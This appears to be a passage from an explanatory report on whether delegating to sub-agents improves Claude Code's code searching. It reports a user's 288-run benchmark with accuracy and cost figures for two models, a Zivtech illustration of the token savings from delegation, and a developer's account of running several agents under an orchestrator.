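Some users have run their own small tests. In November 2026, yunany90, who writes on the Japanese programming site Qiita, tested whether sub-agents help Claude Code search a project. The test had 12 questions about six open-source projects, such as finding every place that creates a particular error. The complete answers contained 151 items. In some runs the agent received only the question, and in others it also had to leave the searching to sub-agents, at low, medium or high reasoning effort. Each combination of question and setup ran three times on each of two models, for 288 runs in total.

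| Set-up | Haiku 5.5, items found | Haiku 5.5, cost per run | Opus 5.5, items found | Opus 5.5, cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 98% | $0.0056 | 100% | $0.16 |
| Sub-agents, low effort | 97% | $0.0098 | 99% | $0.39 |
| Sub-agents, medium effort | 98% | $0.011 | 99% | $0.51 |
| Sub-agents, high effort | 99% | $0.012 | 100% | $0.48 |

Sub-agents also took two to three times as long. The test was unusually careful for a blog post, since yunany90 published the questions, answers and scoring rules before starting. But a single agent already found nearly everything, which left sub-agents little room to improve, and the result could be different on a much larger project. When the prompt didn't mention sub-agents, Claude Code never used them.

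In the same test, the sub-agents ran in the background, and in 210 of the 216 runs that used them, Claude Code's first reply didn't contain the answer. A script that runs the agent and reads only the first reply would miss the answer in nearly all such runs.

Each run ended once the agent had answered, so the test did not measure the main saving from delegation, which comes in later turns. Zivtech's *The Economics of Claude Code* gives the example of a sub-agent that reads 200 files and returns a 2,000-token summary, which spares the main agent from carrying about 150,000 tokens through the next 30 turns. At the $0.40 per million cached tokens from the earlier cost example, carrying the extra text would cost about $1.78. Delegating a search at the end of a session saves none of this. The figures seem to be illustrative, and Zivtech also warns that the results sub-agents send back add a new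 cost.

Some users benefit from having less to keep track of. Groth (2026), in *Orchestrating a One-Person Software Factory*, describes running several coding agents at once, copying bug reports from one conversation to another and trying to remember which agent was changing which code. Since late August, an orchestrator for each project has done this instead. It starts a separate conversation for each piece of work and coordinates them, but builds nothing itself.

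Groth reports that in two weeks the agents made more commits (saved changes) to one app, Backdrop, than Groth had made in five years. The number of commits depends on how finely an agent divides its changes and doesn't measure whether the app improved. Groth was already using several agents before adding the orchestrator, so the comparison isn't with a single agent. Still, Groth's attention now limits the work, and none of the controlled tests measured how much of a person's attention each design requires.
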